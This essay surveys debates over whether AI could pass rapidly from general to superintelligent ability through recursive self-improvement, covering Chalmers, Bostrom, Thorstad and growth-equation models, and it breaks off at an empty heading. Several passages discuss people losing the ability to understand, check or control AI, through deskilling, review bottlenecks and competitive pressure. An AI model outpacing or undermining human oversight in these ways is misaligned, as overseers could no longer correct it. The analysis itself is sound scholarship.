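# From Narrow AI to Superintelligence: Whether It Could Happen Quickly, and Whether People Could Keep Up

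## What narrow, general and superintelligent AI mean, and the four claims at issue

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work people do with their minds, such as translating a letter, recognising a face or proving a theorem. For most of the field's history, each machine did one such job. Single systems can now write, program, do mathematics and hold conversations, and the companies that build them are handing over a growing part of their own research to them. This has given new weight to the idea, raised by Alan Turing in 1951 and the statistician I. J. Good in 1965, that machines might come to surpass people. Good added that such machines would design still better ones. If that happened, especially if it happened quickly, people might lose the ability to understand, check or direct what they had built.

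### Three levels of ability

Narrow AI performs well on one kind of task but cannot carry the skill to others. The term refers only to a system's range, so a narrow system can still outperform people at its task. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence better than the world's top scientists, but it cannot summarise a newspaper article.

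General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), does most kinds of intellectual work about as well as a capable person. For example, a firm could use one such system for bookkeeping, then for drafting contracts, and then teach it an unfamiliar scheduling job, each time getting results like those of a competent employee. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001.

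Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses the best people at nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists. It would have to be much better at physics than the best physicists, at legal strategy than the best lawyers and at diplomacy than the best negotiators. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect "much smarter" than the best human brains.

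These definitions leave a wide gap between "capable person" and "best people". The most widely used scheme for dividing that gap is "Levels of AGI", from the Google DeepMind paper *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The scheme grades performance and generality separately. The examples below come from the paper, and its ratings of general systems reflect the state of AI in 2023.

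| Level | Performance needed | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None in 2023 |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers, image generators | None in 2023 |
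| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (the board game Go) | None in 2023 |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence |

A general system is rated by its minimum performance across most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It is compared only with adults who have the relevant skill, such as people fluent in English for a test of written English. A system could program better than nearly every programmer and still rank as Emerging if it did most other tasks no better than a beginner. Researchers call such a profile jagged, meaning that the system does very well on some tasks but fails at others that people find no harder.

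The levels also explain why well-informed people disagree about whether AGI has arrived. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Morris and colleagues place at the Virtuoso level. Legg's definition, a machine able to do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, fits Competent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the day were already AGI, which fits Emerging. General AI in the sense used here is close to Competent. Superintelligence is somewhat stricter than Superhuman (level 5), since a system that was only slightly better than every person would be Superhuman without being "much smarter" than anyone.

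The scheme has gaps, some of which Morris and colleagues point out themselves. They do not say which tasks count or what share of them a system must master. The scheme also divides generality into only two categories, narrow and general, a criticism that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) attributes to Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel. Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) offers graded levels of generality instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the choice of benchmarks and any later revision of the levels remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the levels.

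Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, try to fill the first of these gaps. They list ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition, and propose to test each with unpublished tasks given to AI systems and people under the same conditions, producing a profile across the ten. Their human sample would be a representative group of adults with at least a secondary education, whereas the levels use skilled adults. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would match almost anyone in such a sample but could still fall well short of the best specialists.

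### How a current model works

The systems behind the present debate are mostly large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, adjusting the numbers after each error. They then train it on demonstrations by human experts and, especially in mathematics and programming, on its own attempts at problems. Software checks the answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a training run at the leading companies can take three months or more.

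The finished model takes in a request and produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To turn the model into an agent, developers add software that gives it instructions and tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code. The model writes a command, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses the result to generate its next step. This may continue for hours, and the agent may hand parts of the job to other agents. An agent's abilities therefore depend on the surrounding software as well as on the model. This complicates testing, and Burnell and colleagues compare the problem to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because they were given a calculator.

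All of this uses compute, the computing power that developers need to train AI, run it and test research ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the other 90% to experiments. An AI system that thought of new research ideas very quickly would still need chips to test them.

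### Faster, more numerous or better

AI could surpass people in more than one way. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises with chapter and page references.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would get through a year's thinking in under nine hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is best at work that can be split into parts. In the guide's example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, somewhat as people can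 do things that other animals cannot. Bostrom thought that any of the three could eventually build the others, so they would differ more in what they can do at first than in what they could bring about in the end.

The collective form is the easiest to quantify. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly one researcher's working day. At that rate, ten trillion tokens a day would match the work of 20 million researchers. The paper allows for an error of a factor of ten either way. The calculation also assumes that AI reaches expert level and that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's, and either assumption could be wrong.

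These forms of superintelligence would be hard to supervise for different reasons. An auditor could in principle follow each step taken by a very fast system, or by one member of a very large group of systems, but there would be too many steps to check. With a system of higher quality, the auditor might not understand even one page of its reasoning, however long they spent reading it.

### Four claims that often travel together

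Warnings about superintelligence usually combine four claims: AI can become general, it can far surpass people, it can go from general to superhuman quickly, and people's understanding and control can fall behind. Evidence for one claim is often presented as evidence for all four, but any of them can be true while the next is false.

AI might become general without becoming superintelligent. Much of what models learn comes from human writing and demonstrations, and Chan and colleagues point out that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for systems more able than themselves. If no other source of training worked as well across most subjects, ability could level off near that of a good professional. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes a scenario in which progress levels off in this way, though the company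 thinks it unlikely.

AI might also go far beyond people, but slowly. *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's next instalment, covers Bostrom's three speeds at which AI could go from human level to superintelligence: slow, over decades or centuries; moderate, over months or years; and fast, over minutes, hours or days. The idea of superintelligence is compatible with all three. Progress could be slow because chip factories take years to build and some experiments cannot be hurried. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving AI software while its usefulness in the wider economy grows at the old pace.

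A fast transition to superintelligence could stay under human supervision. Anthropic sketches a future in which AI does most of the work of AI development while people still set directions and judge results. Suppose a company's agents did ten years' research in one, but no new model could be used until human evaluators had tested and approved it with tools they had good reason to trust. Progress would be very fast by past standards, and people would still be in charge of it. The weak point is the wait for approval, because a company with competitors risks falling behind during each delay. Anthropic itself notes that review becomes the bottleneck if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

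In a slower hypothetical case, hospitals, banks and ministries hand decisions to AI systems over forty years, one kind at a time, and each time because the system has done better than the staff. No single year brings an alarming jump. The specialists who could have caught a bad decision retire, and nobody trains successors because the work no longer exists. Officials still have the legal power to overrule the systems, but they cannot tell when they should, and they could not run the services if they did. Chan and colleagues describe the same mechanism inside AI research, where people who take less part in the work lose "both the opportunities and expertise needed to identify and fix problems". They present it as a danger of automating that research, which they expect to go quickly, but the mechanism would work just as well if automation were slow.

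How much autonomy an AI system has is partly a matter of choice. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from ability, on a scale that runs from a person doing everything, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but the people who deploy a system can still choose a lower one. The claims about speed and control are still related, because a fast transition leaves less time to notice mistakes, build safeguards or agree on limits. This makes a loss of control more likely, though not certain.

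### Recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosion

Two phrases carry much of the argument about speed, and authors use both in incompatible ways.

Sources use "recursive self-improvement" in looser and stricter senses. The loosest covers any help that AI gives in making better AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2026) used it this way, for AI "contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself". Fortune (2026) uses a stricter sense, in which AI designs and builds the next generation "with little human intervention". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the strictest, in which a system designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Cunningham and colleagues object that the loosest sense would fit almost any technology in history, since people have always used tools to make better tools.

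Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on the definition. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, meaning that it could complete most of a given task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. At that point, recursive self-improvement had not begun on Anthropic's strict definition, but it was well under way on the loose one. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, made the latter point in the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, observing that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

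A program can improve itself without getting better at designing programs. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts how AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system from 2017, became stronger than any human Go player by playing millions of games against itself. This made it better at Go but not at designing programs that learn Go, so it had no way to build a successor.

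The meaning of "intelligence explosion" varies just as much. Chan and colleagues mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase for the mathematical case in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the less extreme case in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing hardware or other outside inputs.

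An invented example shows how far apart these are. Suppose the efficiency of AI software doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before (9 months, then 6.75, and so on), with no added staff or chips. Progress is self-sustaining and accelerating from the start, but it takes nine doublings, or about 44 months, before the next doubling needs less than a month, which is the kind of compression Chan and colleagues have in mind. At 48 months, the formula gives infinite efficiency. No real system would get there because, as Chan and colleagues say of such models, some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can run only so fast.

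If each doubling instead took 99% as long as the last, the acceleration would still be self-sustaining, but about ninety years would pass before a doubling took only a month. Compression can also come from outside help. A company whose stock of chips was growing very rapidly might squeeze years of progress into months, then slow down again as soon as the chips stopped arriving.

From here on, "recursive self-improvement" means AI helping to make better AI, which then helps more. Each use of the term comes with an indication of how much of the work people still do. "Intelligence explosion" means years of AI progress happening in months or less, with a note wherever an author means something else. "Self-sustaining acceleration" has the meaning that Cunningham and colleagues give it.

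## Arguments for and against an intelligence explosion

The idea that machines might take control from people is older than the computer. It appears in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Turing (1951) mentioned at the end of *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk on how to make a machine that thinks. Turing proposed building a fairly simple machine and teaching it. A schoolmaster who knew nothing of its inner workings would type remarks to it and press one of two keys, standing for pleasure and pain. The machine would record what it had tried and what happened. Late in its education, it might examine its own rules for making choices and find better ones. Turing thought such machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He said people should expect them "to take control" at some stage.

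Turing's machines get ahead by learning. I. J. Good added the idea of machines that design other machines, which Turing's talk does not mention. In a 1959 report, reproduced in Stafforini's collection of quotations, Good imagines putting a good enough machine to work on an even better one, and concludes that an "explosion" will follow. Later authors cite the version in Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an essay usually dated 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and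 thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

Good's short argument skips some steps. A machine that designs better than any individual person might still do worse than a company with thousands of designers, and companies like that are the ones that build AI. Good also doesn't work out how much better each new machine would be, or how long it would take to make. Most of the later debate is about these gaps.

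### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out in numbered steps, so that opponents would have to name the one they reject. "AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. In outline:

1. AI will exist before long.
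2. If AI exists, AI+ will exist soon after.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will exist soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers thought shorter times were reasonable, but his argument as stated would hold even if superintelligence arrived forty years after human-level AI. He therefore counts any chain of machines that build more intelligent machines as an "intelligence explosion", even a slow one.

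Chalmers gives two arguments for expecting human-level AI. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, ought to manage it faster. Some philosophers object that a machine might behave intelligently without understanding or consciousness, but this is a conceptual dispute that doesn't affect how quickly AI could advance. Chalmers sets it aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

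The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Neither is brain simulation, because a more accurate simulation still only reproduces the same brain. Chalmers expected machine learning to qualify, since developers could improve the learning algorithm and extend the training. Today's large language models come from machine learning, so an extendible method seems more likely than it did in 2010. However, human demonstrations may stop helping once systems overtake the people who give them. Training on problems whose answers software can check avoids this problem, but such problems come mostly from mathematics and programming. Machine learning may therefore extend further in some subjects than in others, and researchers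 can find out how far only by testing it.

### The proportionality assumption

The step from AI+ to AI++ is a more careful version of Good's argument. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than themselves. It will be a better designer than they are, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design, and hence more intelligent than itself. The next machine can do the same, and so on. But the chain is sure to reach superintelligence only if each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and thinks it may be the most promising point for opponents to attack.

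The argument that each AI system will design a more intelligent successor is consistent with both explosive growth and a plateau, depending on how the gains change from one generation to the next. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth successor is over a hundred times as intelligent as the original. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, which is Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, the total gain never passes about 21%. If the gain starts at 10% and each one is nine tenths of the one before, intelligence levels off at a little over two and a half times the starting point.

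Chalmers supports proportionality by comparing Turing with an average person. The difference in their abilities was relatively small, but Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Thorstad adds that the example confuses intelligence with a talent for design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to do what he did. Both criticisms of the example succeed, but they do not show that returns fall quickly. Chalmers also needs proportionality to hold only for some type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

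Chalmers also offers a version of the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. It starts with an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, since better programmers can write systems that program better still. If other abilities that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, rise along with it, they will grow rapidly too. This version does not require a definition of intelligence, but it depends on how strongly the abilities are linked. Chalmers regards that as an open question and expects the link to be weaker for wisdom than for calculation. If the link were weak for all the other abilities, the result would be the "narrow" acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

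Chalmers quotes a separate argument about speed, made by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1996, in which computing speed doubles with every two years of work. Once AI systems do the work, the first doubling takes two years. The next takes one, because the workers now run twice as fast, and the ones after that take six months and then three. If the pattern continues, the intervals add up to four years. Chalmers points out that this could happen without any growth in intelligence, and that a large gain in speed could make up for disappointing gains in intelligence. But the calculation counts only the time spent designing chips. Someone also has to build the factories, and faster design does not shorten physical steps such as waiting for concrete to set.

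### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise once AI reaches human level, because success attracts money and staff. He expects it to rise faster still after the "crossover", when the system does most of the work of improving itself. If recalcitrance stays low during this time, growth is explosive. Bostrom concludes that going from human level to superintelligence will probably take between minutes and years, though it could take longer.

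The ratio is true by definition, so the forecast depends on the reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Bostrom suggests that a system might be missing only one last insight, that a project could buy far more hardware, and that a human-level AI that read very fast could become much more capable almost at once by taking in the whole internet. A participant in the reading group's discussion asked why a system that could read so fast would not already have read the internet on its way to human level. Developers have in fact trained language models on enormous amounts of text from the start, when the models could do little else, so those particular easy gains are no longer left for a human-level system to make.

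For the most explosive case, Bostrom assumes that computer capacity had been doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that improvements get easier as systems get better. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years (Moore's law), but the research behind each doubling grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. If the same is true of AI, recalcitrance rises. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, shows that in Bostrom's own framework, if recalcitrance increases in step with intelligence, as optimisation power does, growth settles to a steady pace and there is no explosion. Benthall is wrong to add that Bostrom ignores this possibility, since Bostrom expects diminishing returns for organisations and eventually for simulated brains. But the case for a fast transition assumes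 that recalcitrance will not rise much between the crossover and superintelligence, and neither Bostrom's arguments nor the history of chips supports this.

### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and ceilings

Thorstad disputes a stronger claim than Chalmers's, that growth in the intelligence of self-improving systems will keep accelerating until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad is willing to suppose that AI may come close to human intelligence, but asks why anyone should expect such growth afterwards.

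Good ideas get harder to find, which is one reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the fish that are easy to catch go first. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. In agriculture, rich countries raised research spending by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The problems themselves get harder, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the difficulty.

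Research effort might grow fast enough to outpace diminishing returns, though. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. On the trends of early 2025, the effort that AI could supply was growing about 25-fold a year, because the hardware for running models grew 2.5-fold and the work done by each unit of it grew tenfold. If, pessimistically, each doubling of effort yields only the same fixed amount of progress, the speed of progress depends on how quickly effort doubles, which takes about 18 years at the human rate and about eleven weeks at the AI rate. Once AI was doing most of the research, progress would therefore be some eighty times faster for as long as that growth lasted. The calculation covers only thinking. If each advance also needs experiments, and the supply of chips to run them on grows much more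 slowly, most of the gain disappears. Measurement can settle this disagreement, and economists have begun to estimate how steeply returns to AI research diminish.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is arithmetical. If nine tenths of a process become instantaneous and the other tenth keeps its old pace, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Mining, factory building and power supply are all candidates for the slow tenth. A bottleneck of that size rules out infinite growth, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit two years of AI progress into ten or eleven weeks, which is enough for an intelligence explosion. If half the process can't be sped up, the pace of progress can at most double, which is too little to count as an explosion. Much therefore depends on how much of AI research consists of waiting for training runs and experiments, which the companies doing the research can find out.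 Forethought expects mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than particle physics or drug development.

Growth also runs into limits. Thorstad describes a 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite in 2026. Population growth had been accelerating, but it then slowed, and the population is now projected to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, accepts that something would stop an intelligence explosion too. But growth usually follows an S-shaped curve, and an explosion needs only the steep middle part. If the curve flattened many orders of magnitude above the starting point, a brief period of explosive growth would account for nearly all of the increase. The argument therefore depends on how high the limit is. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the upper limit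 of intelligence. That is a fair reason to expect that intelligence could rise above the human level, but it doesn't show how long that would take.

Thorstad further argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. For chess and Go, however, performance is measured in Elo rating points, which predict who will win, and every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A linear gain in points is therefore exponential growth in the odds. Whether "intelligence" grew linearly or exponentially depends on the scale chosen, and no experiment can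 show which scale is right. Chalmers had already noted that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument for an explosion works, there is almost certainly another, such as the logarithm of the first, on which it fails.

Several recent models avoid the difficulty by instead measuring how much research labour a given stock of chips can supply. Ord points out that they therefore describe an explosion of labour and do not model the growth of intelligence itself.

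Even if people agreed on a scale, "exponential" growth could be slow or fast. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, gives the example of a savings account at 1% interest, which grows exponentially but never makes its owner suddenly rich. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years.

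### Is intelligence in the machine at all?

François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, rejected the view of intelligence on which the argument for an explosion rests. In his summary of *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he argued that intelligence is situational, so general intelligence does not exist; that people are currently limited by their environment, not their brains; and that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation. On this view, a better brain in the same surroundings would not achieve much more. Chollet also pointed out that science already improves itself, since its results become tools for further research, yet physics, mathematics and medicine had kept advancing at about the same pace while the number of scientists multiplied.

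In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) similarly distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a wider ability to solve problems with the help of things like technology. People can do far more now than in the Stone Age, although their brains have changed little since then.

The dispute is partly about the meaning of "intelligence". Someone who uses the word for whatever lets a civilisation solve problems can agree with nearly everything Chollet says and still ask how fast that capacity might grow. The dispute is also partly factual, and Chollet's factual case has weaknesses. A chimpanzee raised in a human household has language, tools and teachers around it but does not become an engineer, so brains matter as well as surroundings. AI systems also have access to the surroundings Chollet has in mind. They learn from the written record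 of human culture, use browsers and run programs, and their developers can pass on whatever one copy finds out to all the others. Chollet's argument is strong against the idea that a lone machine could think its way to superintelligence in a sealed room, but weaker against the idea that a million copies with the tools of a modern laboratory could get there. Science's steady pace despite growing effort is another instance of the fishing-pond problem, and the same reply about quantity applies.

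Benthall makes the argument about surroundings more precise by treating intelligence as prediction: a system begins with some expectations and revises them as data come in. Such a system can improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are perfect. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can start from better expectations, but it has no intelligent way to choose these without evidence. Or it can get better data, which it has to collect from the world. A self-improving system would therefore mainly need new hardware and data, and both may become harder to get. However, a limit matters only to a system that is close to it, and Benthall does not estimate how close AI systems are. Researchers also routinely improve a system's starting expectations by trying many designs and keeping those that learn best, and an AI could do the same. Benthall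 does not regard the argument as decisive.

James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, writing in *Science* in 2026, also see intelligence as social, but they expect an intelligence explosion. They mean the growth of a large and varied society of AI agents and people, which would be more like the growth of a city than the emergence of a single giant mind. If they are right, looking for the moment when one system passes human level is a mistake, because the abilities that matter will belong to the society as a whole.

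An intelligence explosion might take place in a society of smaller minds, like Bostrom's collective superintelligence, and its speed would then depend on how much the society relied on people. A society whose members were mostly AI could grow as quickly as its owners could add chips, while one that needed people at every step would be limited by the time it takes to train them and hold meetings. Large groups also waste effort through duplication and poor coordination, and whether AI agents waste less is an empirical question.

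### Many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson, who argued with Yudkowsky at length in the Foom Debate, doubts that a single project could race ahead of everyone else. Hanson thinks technology advances through many small innovations spread across many firms. On this view, a firm with slightly better AI has a slight advantage, which its competitors soon copy or buy. Hanson also asks why the explosion argument does not apply to other tools that help people make better tools. *Superintelligence 6* mentions his example, an ambitious plan by the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart for a set of computer tools that would rapidly improve itself.

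In an example from the reading-group guide, Google makes searching 10% faster, and its own staff spend half a percent of their working time on searches. The company saves 0.05% of its time, so its next improvement arrives very slightly sooner. Feedback of this kind has always existed but has never led to an explosion, because each tool does such a small part of the work. That reason would not apply to an AI that could do most of the work of AI research. Anthropic's figure for research led by Claude, under human supervision, is 26%, which is far above half a percent but far below the whole.

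Hanson's argument is stronger on who would benefit. If innovations are small and leak quickly, no single company or country is likely to get far ahead. But the whole industry could still speed up together, and the leaks would help, since every firm would build on what the others had found. So someone who expects an intelligence explosion can accept most of what Hanson says about small innovations. The main disagreement is over how large a lead one project could get, and outsiders can track the gap between the best company and its rivals.

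### From capability to effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the economic effects of AI to unfold over decades, even if the technology itself advances quickly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing new methods, building products, and getting people and organisations to use them. Each happens at its own pace, and the last is usually the slowest. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange their buildings, production lines and jobs. Self-driving cars performed well in demonstrations years before they were reliable enough to carry passengers without a driver, and their makers had to collect safety data at each stage before moving on to the next. Hospitals and banks have good reason to move even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that people can stay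 in control as these changes happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is persuasive about hospitals, but an AI company that uses its own systems for research faces fewer obstacles. The people who build the systems also use them, they need no regulator's approval to try them, and a failed experiment rarely hurts anyone. AI research could therefore accelerate sharply inside a few companies while most of the economy was still getting used to older models. In that case, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about the economy, as would those who predict an explosion in AI development. But AI development still depends partly on the wider economy, because the companies need chips, power stations and paying customers, and they may run short of money if customers are slow to find uses for AI.

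### Deciding against it

Chalmers considered these structural obstacles and concluded that none was likely to prevent an explosion. Motivation seemed the most serious obstacle, since people might decide not to build such systems or might stop others from doing so. The systems themselves might also decline to build successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they saw it was not in their interest. A single system that strongly wanted to create better ones could overcome this reluctance, but perhaps only if it came first, since other advanced systems might otherwise be able to hold it back.

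In 2026 Ord listed possible deliberate restrictions, including careful monitoring, a monthly limit on capability increases, compulsory pauses when systems reach certain levels, and bans on some approaches to self-improvement. Chalmers had discussed whether human-level AI might be prevented with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. The consensus there was that the United States government would not try to prevent it, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to develop it first. That reasoning assumes that rival governments could not agree to hold back together and check that the others were complying.

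## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

Better AI supplies more research effort, but each further improvement takes more effort than the last. The case for an intelligence explosion depends on which effect is stronger. Words alone can't settle this, so economists and philosophers have expressed both effects as equations and tried to estimate the values in them. Most of their models adapt the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of how research makes a whole economy more productive.

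### The growth equation

In the version that Chan and colleagues use, A stands for the quality of AI software, for example how little compute a system of a given ability needs. E stands for the effective amount of research labour. In each unit of time, software quality increases by

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is E^λ ÷ A^β.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 41% faster, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the research staff stays the same size, the growth rate halves every time software quality doubles.

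When AI systems do all the research, software that runs twice as efficiently lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate then depends only on A^(λ−β). Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because the workforce has doubled, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, which means that the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady percentage rate, and if r is below 1, that rate gradually falls.

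The link between E and A is easiest to defend when A measures the cost of running a system. But software progress can also make systems more capable instead of more numerous, and then the equation works only if a system that scores twice as high on A is worth twice as many researchers. Chan and colleagues call this assumption potentially questionable.

Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent on A in the combined equation, which is 1 + λ − β. Both versions of r cross 1 where λ = β but usually differ elsewhere. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, λ/β is 1.4 while Ord's r is 1.2. From here on, r means λ/β.

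### Two worked examples

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three branches of AI research, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly the time better software has recently taken to halve the compute needed for training. The growth rate passes ten times its starting value within nine doublings, which take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months. By then, progress that would have taken a year at the original pace takes about five weeks.

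With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, r is 0.8, so each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, and nine doublings take about 75 months.

| Doubling of software quality | Months it takes if r = 1.39 | Months it takes if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 10.3 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 13.6 |
| All nine together | 17 | 75 |

The ratio r determines whether progress speeds up, but the pace also depends on λ and β separately. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers get in each other's way. Jones's model caps λ at 1 for that reason. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, β is about 0.72, and progress reaches the tenfold pace after about 23 months instead of 17.

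Both examples also start from today's pace, although full automation might suddenly enlarge the workforce. Suppose automation made research ten times faster on the first day. With r = 0.8, progress would then slow down continuously, but the nine doublings would still take only about seven and a half months, compared with more than three years at today's pace. A value of r below 1 therefore rules out a self-sustaining acceleration, but not an intelligence explosion.

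### Estimates of r

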